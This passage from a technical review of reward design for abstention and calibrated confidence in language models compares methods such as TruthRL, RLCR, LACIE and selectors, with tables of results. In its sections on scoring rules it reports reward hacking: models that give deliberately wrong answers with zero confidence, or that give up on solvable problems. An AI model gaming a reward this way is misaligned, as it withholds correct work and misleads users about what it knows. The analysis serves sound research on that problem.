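A little algebra shows how a strict grader can cause this. Suppose it recognises only a share g of right answers and marks the others wrong. Answering earns pg − (1 − pg) on average, so it pays only when

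$$p > \frac{1}{2g}.$$

If the grader marks only 60% of right answers as correct, the confidence above which answering scores better than abstaining rises from 50% to 83%. If it marks fewer than half as correct, abstaining is always best. A checker that rejects good answers because of their wording therefore encourages abstaining. Guessing becomes more attractive when raters miss errors.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

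In principle a developer can make the model more or less cautious by changing one number. With rewards of 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers, an abstention reward of a gives a threshold of (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
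| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They concluded that 0 was the best training reward for abstaining, but their score also gives abstentions 0, so it favours a model trained with that value. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the third model scores highest, with 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2 for the second.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the same reward for two smaller models, a 2-billion-parameter IBM Granite model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The questions came from medical entrance exams, and the researchers added "I don't know" to the four options for each question.

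| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

The top row is expected, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never beats guessing at a 25% threshold. Granite got 47% right before training, so it had reason to abstain often once the threshold reached 50%. But 71% of the answers it still gave at that threshold were right, so abstaining on everything at 65% was probably too much.

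Jha and colleagues concluded that rewards for abstaining between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. This does not hold for Granite in their table, and the evidence from Qwen3 is weak. Offering Qwen3 the option to abstain, without training, gave 65.4% right answers, 27.3% wrong answers and 7.3% abstentions. Training with a reward of 0 did not change the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by ten points. Training with a reward of 0.3 lowered both shares by about 17 points, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The test set had around 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by about ten points.

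On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning alone didn't change that. Goldberg had foreseen this problem, since a reward can't strengthen a reply that never appears. Jha and colleagues therefore began with supervised training in which "I don't know" was the target for a random 30% of the examples. After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Using "I don't know" as the target for the questions that Granite had got wrong, as R-Tuning does, worked less well, with 21% right, 34% wrong and 44% abstentions. They suspected that this was because "I don't know" was the target for about 60% of that training set.

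Larger experiments found that the abstention reward gave much less control over coverage. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated TruthRL training with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, the most and least cautious versions differed in coverage by less than 5 percentage points. Raising the abstention reward sometimes made the model answer more questions.

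GRPO explains part of this. In the earlier table, an abstention in a group of abstentions and wrong answers has an advantage of 1.29. An abstention reward of −0.5 or 0.5 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. The exact abstention reward affects the advantages only in groups with all three outcomes. But Jha and colleagues also used GRPO, so something else must explain their larger swings. The reason may be that multiple-choice questions leave models with many middling probabilities, so moving the threshold changes the best reply to more questions.

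### Letting the user set the threshold

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance trained a model using the announced penalty that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They wanted *behavioural calibration*, which they define with two conditions. The model should be right on more than a share t of the questions it answers, and it should have been able to get less than a share t right of those it abstains on. The second condition rules out a model that meets the first by answering only the easiest questions.

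For every training problem they drew t at random between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. This failed to teach their Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to respond to t. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model abstained about equally often whatever the value of t, even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. They concluded that random thresholds made the learning signal too noisy, and trained models to state a confidence instead.

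Another ByteDance team later made the announced penalty work. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the cancelling effect just described. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model rarely received any signal about the penalty's size. The team stopped dividing by the standard deviation and rescaled the rewards so that targets near 100% didn't dominate training. On average across eight benchmarks, raising the target in the prompt from 10% to 90% made the 4-billion-parameter model abstain on 49% of questions instead of 19%. Accuracy among its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

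A target can also be set in words. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c between them for a safe fallback, such as abstaining or undoing a change to a database. This makes c the threshold for answering. They trained one model on five values of c, each with its own instruction. The instruction for c = 0 told the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, while the one for c = 0.8 told it to be careful and avoid guessing. They also changed the training objective, because ordinary methods sometimes taught the model to fall back every time.

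On AIME, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. The model avoided about 23 errors for each success it lost, but AIME inflates that ratio because the model could solve at most about a fifth of the problems, so it had many errors to avoid and few right answers to lose. Even in the cautious setting, no more than two thirds of its answers were right, whereas a model that maximised a reward with c at 0.8 would answer only when at least 80% sure.

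The same training sometimes also improved success. In the game Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares and loses by hitting a mine. Arora and colleagues counted running out of turns without hitting a mine as a fallback. Giving this fallback a reward of 0.5 raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4% and lowered the share lost to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggested that playing safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

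### Leaving the decision to a separate selector

A separate *selector* can handle abstention instead of the language model. It estimates the probability that a finished answer is right and shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Changing the threshold then requires no retraining.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their reinforcement learning reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. They trained four versions, three times each. The versions differed in group size, the mix of thresholds and whether the penalty followed the threshold in the prompt.

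The researchers trained the selector, a small add-on, to predict from a question and answer whether the answer was right. For training data, they had the original model answer 2,000 questions four times each and labelled the 8,000 answers right or wrong. The simpler alternative was a filter that prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and converts the response to a probability. They adjusted both on a further 500 questions so that the probabilities matched how often answers were right.

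These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The score uses the rewards above, so always abstaining earns 0.

| Method | Coverage | Errors among answers | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | −2.7 to 0.9 |
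| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 |

On average, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer mistakes, and its score was higher in all three training runs. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two answers out of a possible 2,000.

Terven and colleagues found that all four versions trained with reinforcement learning scored far better than the untrained model with the same prompt. They describe the differences between the four as inconclusive because these changed direction from one run to another. None of the four beat the simple filter on average, though they trained on only 504 questions. The twelve runs took almost 24 hours on one machine, while the three selectors took less than two. In an earlier experiment by the same team, penalising mistakes led to a score 16.7 points higher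 on TriviaQA than using a reward that treated abstentions and errors alike.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked why reinforcement learning had looked better than selection in earlier comparisons. Suppose a model gets a share r₀ of questions wrong when it answers all of them, and a method then reduces coverage to c. The share of errors among the remaining answers is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

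G_ans is the net number of wrong answers the method corrects, divided by the number of questions it answers. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a selector withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, then 16 of the 70 answers shown are wrong, an error rate of 22.9%. A method that withholds equally well but also corrects 3 of those 16 lowers the error rate to 18.6%.

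TruthRL's lead came from improving the model's answers rather than from choosing better when to abstain. Of the questions TruthRL abstained on, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a selector that sampled several answers and measured how much they disagreed in meaning. But TruthRL improved the model's answers by 5.1 points on average, which adding a selector to the original model couldn't do.

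The researchers trained models for accuracy alone, with the binary reward, and then added a selector. Their best selector was a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. At equal coverage, models with this selector made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. They beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. The main reason to use a selector is therefore the ability to choose the threshold after training, more than any gain in accuracy.

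Training with the binary reward seems harmful when the language model itself has to decide whether to answer, because it teaches the model never to abstain. The same training is useful when a selector makes that decision.

### Whether the boundary carries over to new questions

Developers can't train on every subject users will ask about, so the training has to carry over to new ones. In one test, training Llama with TruthRL only on factual questions cut its errors on grade-school mathematics from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly raised its right answers. R-Tuning made the same model abstain on 91.3% of those problems, most of which it had been able to solve.

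Arora and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction by evaluating a model trained on mathematics on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions from many fields that includes unanswerable and underspecified ones. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its abstentions that were warranted with the share of warranted abstentions that it made. The score rose from 0.47 under a fairly bold instruction to 0.68 under the most cautious one. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of similar size scored 0.59.

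Recalling obscure facts was harder. He and colleagues trained on mathematics and on HotpotQA, then tested on several other datasets. These are the results for their 30-billion-parameter model. The shortfall is how far the model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell below the target, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%. As before, a model that always abstains scores 0.

| Test | Right when made to answer | Shortfall: accuracy training | Shortfall: announced targets | Score: accuracy training | Score: announced targets |
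|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 3.8 points | 0.9 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| AIME | 27.3% | 22.1 | 0 | −16.9 | 9.1 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 26.5 | 20.9 | −19.8 | −1.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 8.3% | 37.2 | 36.8 | −30.9 | −13.2 |

On AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, which test factual knowledge, training improved the model's scores by making it abstain more. It still scored lower than a model that always abstains. On SimpleQA Verified, the answers it gave were hardly closer to the target than before training.

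Selectors have the same weakness. Terven and colleagues moved theirs from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, without readjusting it. It answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43.0% of those wrong, for a score of −1.2 per hundred. The filter did worse, at −3.1. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA), but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. A developer could correct them with a few hundred labelled examples of the new kind, but not for a subject nobody had anticipated.

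Strict grading accounts for some of that failure. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference after minor normalisation. They reviewed a sample of 150 replies and found 40 right answers that this rule had marked wrong. Correcting the sampled NQ-Open answers alone raised the selector's score to −0.4, which is too close to 0 to say that always abstaining would have been better.

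### Scores of large commercial models

Most of these experiments used small models. Wu and colleagues also asked larger ones for an answer and a numerical confidence on SimpleQA, the test from which SimpleQA Verified derives. They report how often each model was right, and how often it would make the right decision if it withheld every answer below 50% confidence. A right decision means giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one. Subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right decisions gives the score under rewards of 1, 0 and −1:

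| Model | Right when made to answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it withholds answers below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | −12 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 9 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | −2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | −38 | −3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 6.2% | −88 | −80 |
| The same, trained to state confidence | 5.8% | −88 | −40 |

Gemini answered the most questions correctly but gained almost nothing from withholding answers, because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 answered fewer correctly but scored higher overall. Withholding answers raised Claude's score by even more than GPT-5's, but left it slightly below 0. These models date from 2025 and all have newer successors, and the scores depend on a cut-off that the models didn't apply themselves.

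When the models had to decide for themselves whether to answer, GPT-5 rarely abstained. Wei and colleagues found that, across the four TruthRL test sets, it answered 65.1% of questions correctly and 28.3% incorrectly, and abstained on about 7%. OpenAI's o3 abstained on less than 1% of questions and got 32.7% wrong. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 28%, and got 50.9% right and 21.0% wrong. When they answered, GPT-5 was right 70% of the time and the Llama model 71%, so the Llama model made fewer mistakes mainly because it answered fewer questions.

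## Rewarding the confidence a model states

A model that says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold decides for the user whether its answer is worth relying on. It could instead always answer, state how likely the answer is to be right, and leave that decision to the user. To train this, a developer needs a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence, and that is highest on average when the model states its actual confidence.

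### Proper scoring rules

The obvious reward adds the stated confidence q for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is (2p − 1)q. The model then does best by stating 100% when p is above 50% and zero when p is below it, even if an honest number would be in between. The PPO-C method of Leng and colleagues creates the same incentive.

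A *proper scoring rule* is a score that is best, on average, when the forecaster states the true probability. The simplest is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome c, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

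The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the penalties are:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Another proper rule is the *log score*, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A wrong answer scores −4.6 at 99% confidence and −6.9 at 99.9%, and the score has no lower limit.

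Both rules reward the model for stating its true confidence in a given answer, but the model also chooses the answer. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct gets an average penalty of 0.21 when the model reports that confidence honestly. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets no penalty if the model gives it zero confidence. The model therefore scores best on any question it isn't sure of by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of the two scores alone, and its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four of their datasets.

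### Paying for right answers as well

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a point for being right. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A right answer stated with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, it earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so answers more likely to be right earn more. Suppose that, in the Suez example, 1869 has a 60% chance of being right and 1859 a 40% chance. On average, answering 1869 at 60% earns 0.36, answering 1859 at 40% earns 0.16, and answering 1066 at 0% earns nothing.

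Their theorem states both properties: for any answer the reward is highest when q equals p, and among honest reports it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. They also work out which other scoring rules would do. Let a right answer earn λ, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the penalties for stating q when right and when wrong. The honest reward W then changes with p at the rate

$$W'(p) = \lambda - \big[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\big].$$

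A small change in q has no effect because q is already at its best value, so only the direct effect of p is left. Better answers earn more reward only if the bracket never exceeds λ. For the Brier score, the bracket is 1 − 2p, which is never above 1, so one point for a correct answer is just enough.

For the log score, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward for being right can always offset it. With λ at 1, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right, honestly reported, earns about −0.23 on average. An honestly reported guess breaks even only when its chance of being right reaches about 65%.

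Damani and colleagues had this argument but little evidence that models would exploit the flaw. Tan and colleagues went looking for it. They trained the same small Qwen model with several rewards, on difficult mathematics problems and on a version of HotpotQA with two of the source passages removed at random. The table gives the share of right answers:

| Reward | HotpotQA variant, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
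|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, log penalty times 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

Doubling the Brier penalty is enough to create a bad incentive, because the honest reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. In the last row, the smaller weight makes an honest attempt worthwhile for any answer with more than a 1-in-203 chance of being correct. The bad incentive doesn't always have a noticeable effect, though. On ordinary HotpotQA, the double Brier penalty and the full log penalty each lowered accuracy by a point or less.

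Some of the deliberately wrong answers were replies such as "Unknown" with zero confidence, which amounts to abstaining. A model that did this only when its chance of answering correctly was below 50% would follow the same rule that TruthRL's ternary reward sets. On DeepMath, however, the model gave up on every problem, including those it could have solved.

RLCR is also related to the announced penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Terven and colleagues used a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a system shows an answer only when its stated confidence q exceeds t, a right answer earns an average of q − q²/2 over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and a wrong one earns −q²/2. These values are exactly half of RLCR's reward, so RLCR in effect trains the model for all thresholds at once. Wu and colleagues found that drawing t at random made the training signal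 too noisy. RLCR needs no random draws because its formula already averages over t.

Tan and colleagues prove that other weightings of the thresholds also give a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A developer with cautious users can therefore put more weight on high thresholds, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Models trained this way tended to state lower confidence. But the reward that most favored caution also cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%, so a reward can lower accuracy even without an incentive to answer wrongly.

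### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. For each question, the model reasons, answers, analyses what might be wrong with the answer and then states its confidence as a number. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two passages. Each training question came with eight passages, but the researchers had removed one of the needed passages for a third of the questions and both for another third. The model therefore practised both on questions it could answer and on questions where it could mostly only guess.

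They tested it on 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions with both passages present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. One comparison added a *classifier*, a second model of the same size that read each finished answer and estimated whether it was right.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
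|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The difference in accuracy on HotpotQA could be noise with only 1,000 questions, so training for honest confidence reduced accuracy little, if at all. The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37 there and an AUROC at chance, which is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR more than halved that model's calibration error, to 0.21, which is still large.

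The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its HotpotQA error rose only to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The RLCR model had a low calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, but it could have scored about zero by stating 62%, its average accuracy, as its confidence in every answer. Its Brier score would then have been 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. Its actual Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness. Lowering confidence to average accuracy would therefore have produced most of the improvement. Only about 0.03 came from separating correct answers from incorrect ones, which is consistent with the RLCR model's AUROC of 0.69.

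Results in mathematics were similar. Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers and averaged the test results over three sets of problems. RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for correctness training. The classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR but was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67).

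The model's analyses of its mathematical solutions were generic, so the researchers tried a supervised warm-up on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC to 0.78 and cut the calibration error to 0.08. On five unfamiliar datasets, calibration error was also lower (0.18 against 0.25), but accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the warm-up made the model forget some of what it had known.

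### Several answers, and several samples

A well-calibrated model shouldn't state 80% confidence in two conflicting answers to the same question, such as 1869 in one reply and 1859 in the next. Damani and colleagues sampled repeated answers to each question, averaged the model's stated confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%, as they should, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 100%.

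One remedy is to have the model list the candidates together. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to replies with several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. When only one answer can be correct, the confidences must sum to no more than 100%. For a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, their model assigned 40% confidence to tuberculosis and 30% each to pneumonia and bronchitis.

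On a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can count as right, a model trained to list several diagnoses in one reply got an average of 0.77 right out of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate replies from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. It also used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. The reward for a right diagnosis is the same anywhere in the list, so training does little to put the best one first.

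*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) drops the stated confidence number because it varied even among sampled answers with the same meaning. Its reward instead uses the group of answers that GRPO already samples. The reward is higher for a right answer that agrees with the rest of the group and for a wrong answer that disagrees with it. Agreement then serves as the measure of confidence. The drawback is that a single reply shows the user no sign of doubt, so the system has to sample several and check whether they agree.

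### Training only the confidence

The log score is safe if the model can't change its answer to get a better score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer first, then treated the answer as fixed and used PPO to train only the confidence the model stated afterward, from 0 to 10. The reward calculation kept that confidence, as a probability, slightly away from 0 and 1 so that no penalty was infinite.

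On TriviaQA, the calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and the AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than RLCR's did on HotpotQA, although TriviaQA tests recall and HotpotQA tests reading and reasoning. A supervised classifier that used the model's internal activations had a slightly lower calibration error (0.019) but also a lower AUROC (0.817). PPO-M and PPO-C, which don't use an answer key, left the calibration error at 0.33 and 0.36.

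The skill carried over in part. On medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error hardly changed (0.282 before, 0.293 after), but the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, which means the model's stated confidence had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who tracked only calibration error would have missed that improvement.

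Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained the answer along with the confidence, using the reward 1 − 2(c − q)². This is a Brier score with no separate reward for correctness, so a wrong answer given with zero confidence gets the same reward as a correct answer given with full confidence. Their Mistral model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell slightly during reinforcement learning, from 37.1% to 35.9%, but did not collapse as it did for the Qwen model of Tan and colleagues. Training took only about an hour, which may have been too short for the model to learn to exploit this loophole.

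Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning lowered the error in their model's stated confidence on HotpotQA from 0.370 to 0.356. These numbers aren't comparable with the others, because they average the gap between confidence and outcome for each answer, without grouping answers. This measure isn't proper, meaning that honest confidence doesn't always get the best expected score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, honest confidence scores 0.42 on average and claiming certainty scores 0.30, where lower is better. With 35.9% of its answers right, the model could have scored 0.359 by stating zero confidence every time. Better evidence comes from a set of questions about supplied passages, where the model's confidence averaged 74% on answerable questions and 50% on unanswerable ones.

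Xu and colleagues also trained the model to explain its uncertainty. They sampled 100 answers to each training question, had GPT-4 summarise where the answers disagreed, and used the summaries as demonstrations. In one example, the model was unsure of a town's founding year because it couldn't determine which town the Howard Centre was in. It gave Letchworth, founded in 1903, as the most likely location, but also mentioned the correct one, Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920. A reader could check the centre's location in seconds, but wouldn't have known to do so from a confidence score such as 60% alone.

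### Judging words by their effect on a reader

Most users see words instead of numbers, and no list of hedges covers all the ways words convey confidence. For example, a model may add "I remember reading about it in school" to a wrong answer, and the invented memory makes the answer more believable. One way to deal with this is to base the reward on how the wording affects readers rather than on the wording itself.

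Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *LACIE*, did this with preference pairs. A Mistral model gave ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second model, the *listener*, saw each reply with the answer itself blanked out and decided from the rest whether to accept it. An answer key showed which replies were right. The researchers then ranked the possible outcomes, best first:

1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that the listener rejects (equally good);
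2. a right answer that the listener rejects;
3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts.

They built about 14,000 pairs from this ranking and used them to train models with DPO. Ordinary preference data slightly penalises hedging, while these pairs favour a hedge whenever the answer is wrong. But the pairs record only which answer is better, so they can't capture how much worse a confident wrong answer is than a hesitant right one. The ranking also treats a hesitant wrong answer as equal to a confident right one, which is the weakness of the Brier score on its own. In practice, accuracy on the questions the models still answered stayed about the same.

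Five people then judged answers to trivia questions that they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers and 31 right ones from the original Mistral model, compared with 17 wrong and 30 right from the trained model. The study had fewer than 80 usable questions per model, but the drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant.

In automatic tests the trained model also abstained on 25% of questions, up from 1%, although the training replies included no abstentions. On TruthfulQA its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The model was sometimes rude when it was confident. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for answering December with 100% confidence.

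### Long answers

A single paragraph from a model can mix reliable claims with shaky and invented ones. Suppose a biography makes four claims, two of them true, and ends with "I am 50% confident in this". That figure matches the share of true claims, but the reader can't tell from it which two to check. Training on a score for the whole passage has the same problem, because a poor score doesn't show which claim needed the hedge.

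Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea of rewarding the reader's response to whole paragraphs. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Training has two stages:

- The base model, Llama 2 7B, writes several paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merges them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries teaches the model to write "I estimate a 30% chance of ..." and similar phrases.
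- In reinforcement learning, the model writes a paragraph and a simulated reader then faces a trivia question on the topic. The reader lists the answers that the paragraph suggests and gives each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability on the true answer.

The log score does no harm here because it applies to the probability the reader assigns to the true answer, rather than to the model's own answer. If the reader assigns the true answer 60% after reading the paragraph, the reward is −0.51, and if the reader assigns it 10%, the reward is −2.30. A paragraph that offers a wrong answer and disclaims it gives the reader no reason to assign probability to the true one, so it scores very badly.

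Their main comparison was a model that they trained with reinforcement learning to include the right answer, with no reward for expressing doubt. Simulated readers used both models' paragraphs to answer questions from four datasets:

| Questions | Factuality training: accuracy | Calibration error | Reader-based training: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 0.367 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
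| Jeopardy | 64.1% | 0.359 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% | 0.439 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.9% | 0.342 |

Human readers' forecasts on TriviaQA showed the same pattern. The first stage alone reduced the TriviaQA error to 0.166, so reinforcement learning contributed less than half of the improvement there. As with RLCR, the error was larger on material less similar to the training questions. Band and colleagues also checked that their model wasn't just stating its average accuracy every time. Its confidence covered a wide range and tracked its accuracy across that range.

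The researchers then asked for biographies of 500 people, a task absent from training, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The model's individual claims were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the models trained without confidence statements. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from vagueness, since the researchers noticed that their models made more claims that were correct but less precise. In its paragraph on the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 50% confidence to the claim that he had designed cars for Williams, Benetton and Lotus, which is a useful warning, since only Benetton is right. But it gave 90% confidence to the claim that he had won design awards including the "Loeb Award", which is a prize for business journalism.

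Because each training paragraph comes with a single question, claims that the question isn't about get little feedback. *Claim-level* methods score every claim. In *LoVeC* (2025), the model attaches a confidence to each statement, a fact-checker marks the statement as true or false, and a log-based reward compares the two. Suppose that in the biography with four claims, the model gives 90% to both true claims and one false claim, and 50% to the other false claim. With Brier penalties, which are easier to add up than log-based rewards, the penalties are 0.01 for each true claim, 0.81 for the confident mistake and 0.25 for the hedged mistake. The confident mistake accounts for three quarters of the total, and lowering its confidence to 20% would remove nearly all of its penalty.

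Scoring every claim also gives the model a reason to leave out doubtful ones. A claim with a 50% chance of being true incurs an average penalty of 0.25 even when the model reports that probability honestly, compared with about 0.05 for a claim with a 95% chance. A passage of safe platitudes therefore has a very low average penalty. *LoVeC* adds other rewards, including one for informativeness, to keep the text useful. Band and colleagues' simulated reader also encourages the model to be informative on whatever its question asks about, because the reader can't assign any probability to an answer that the paragraph never mentions.

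## What the optimiser does with a graded reward

A graded reward can favour the behaviour a developer wants and still train the model to do something else. The arithmetic so far shows which replies earn the most on average, but what the model learns also depends on which replies the optimiser samples and how strongly each one changes the model.

### Too few abstentions to reward

Goldberg worried that a model might never say "I don't know", which would leave no such answers to reward. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, looked for this in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Five open-weight models almost never gave up when the prompt didn't invite them to, even on puzzles they usually failed. Most of the failures looked like solutions but contained a subtle error, such as using a number twice.

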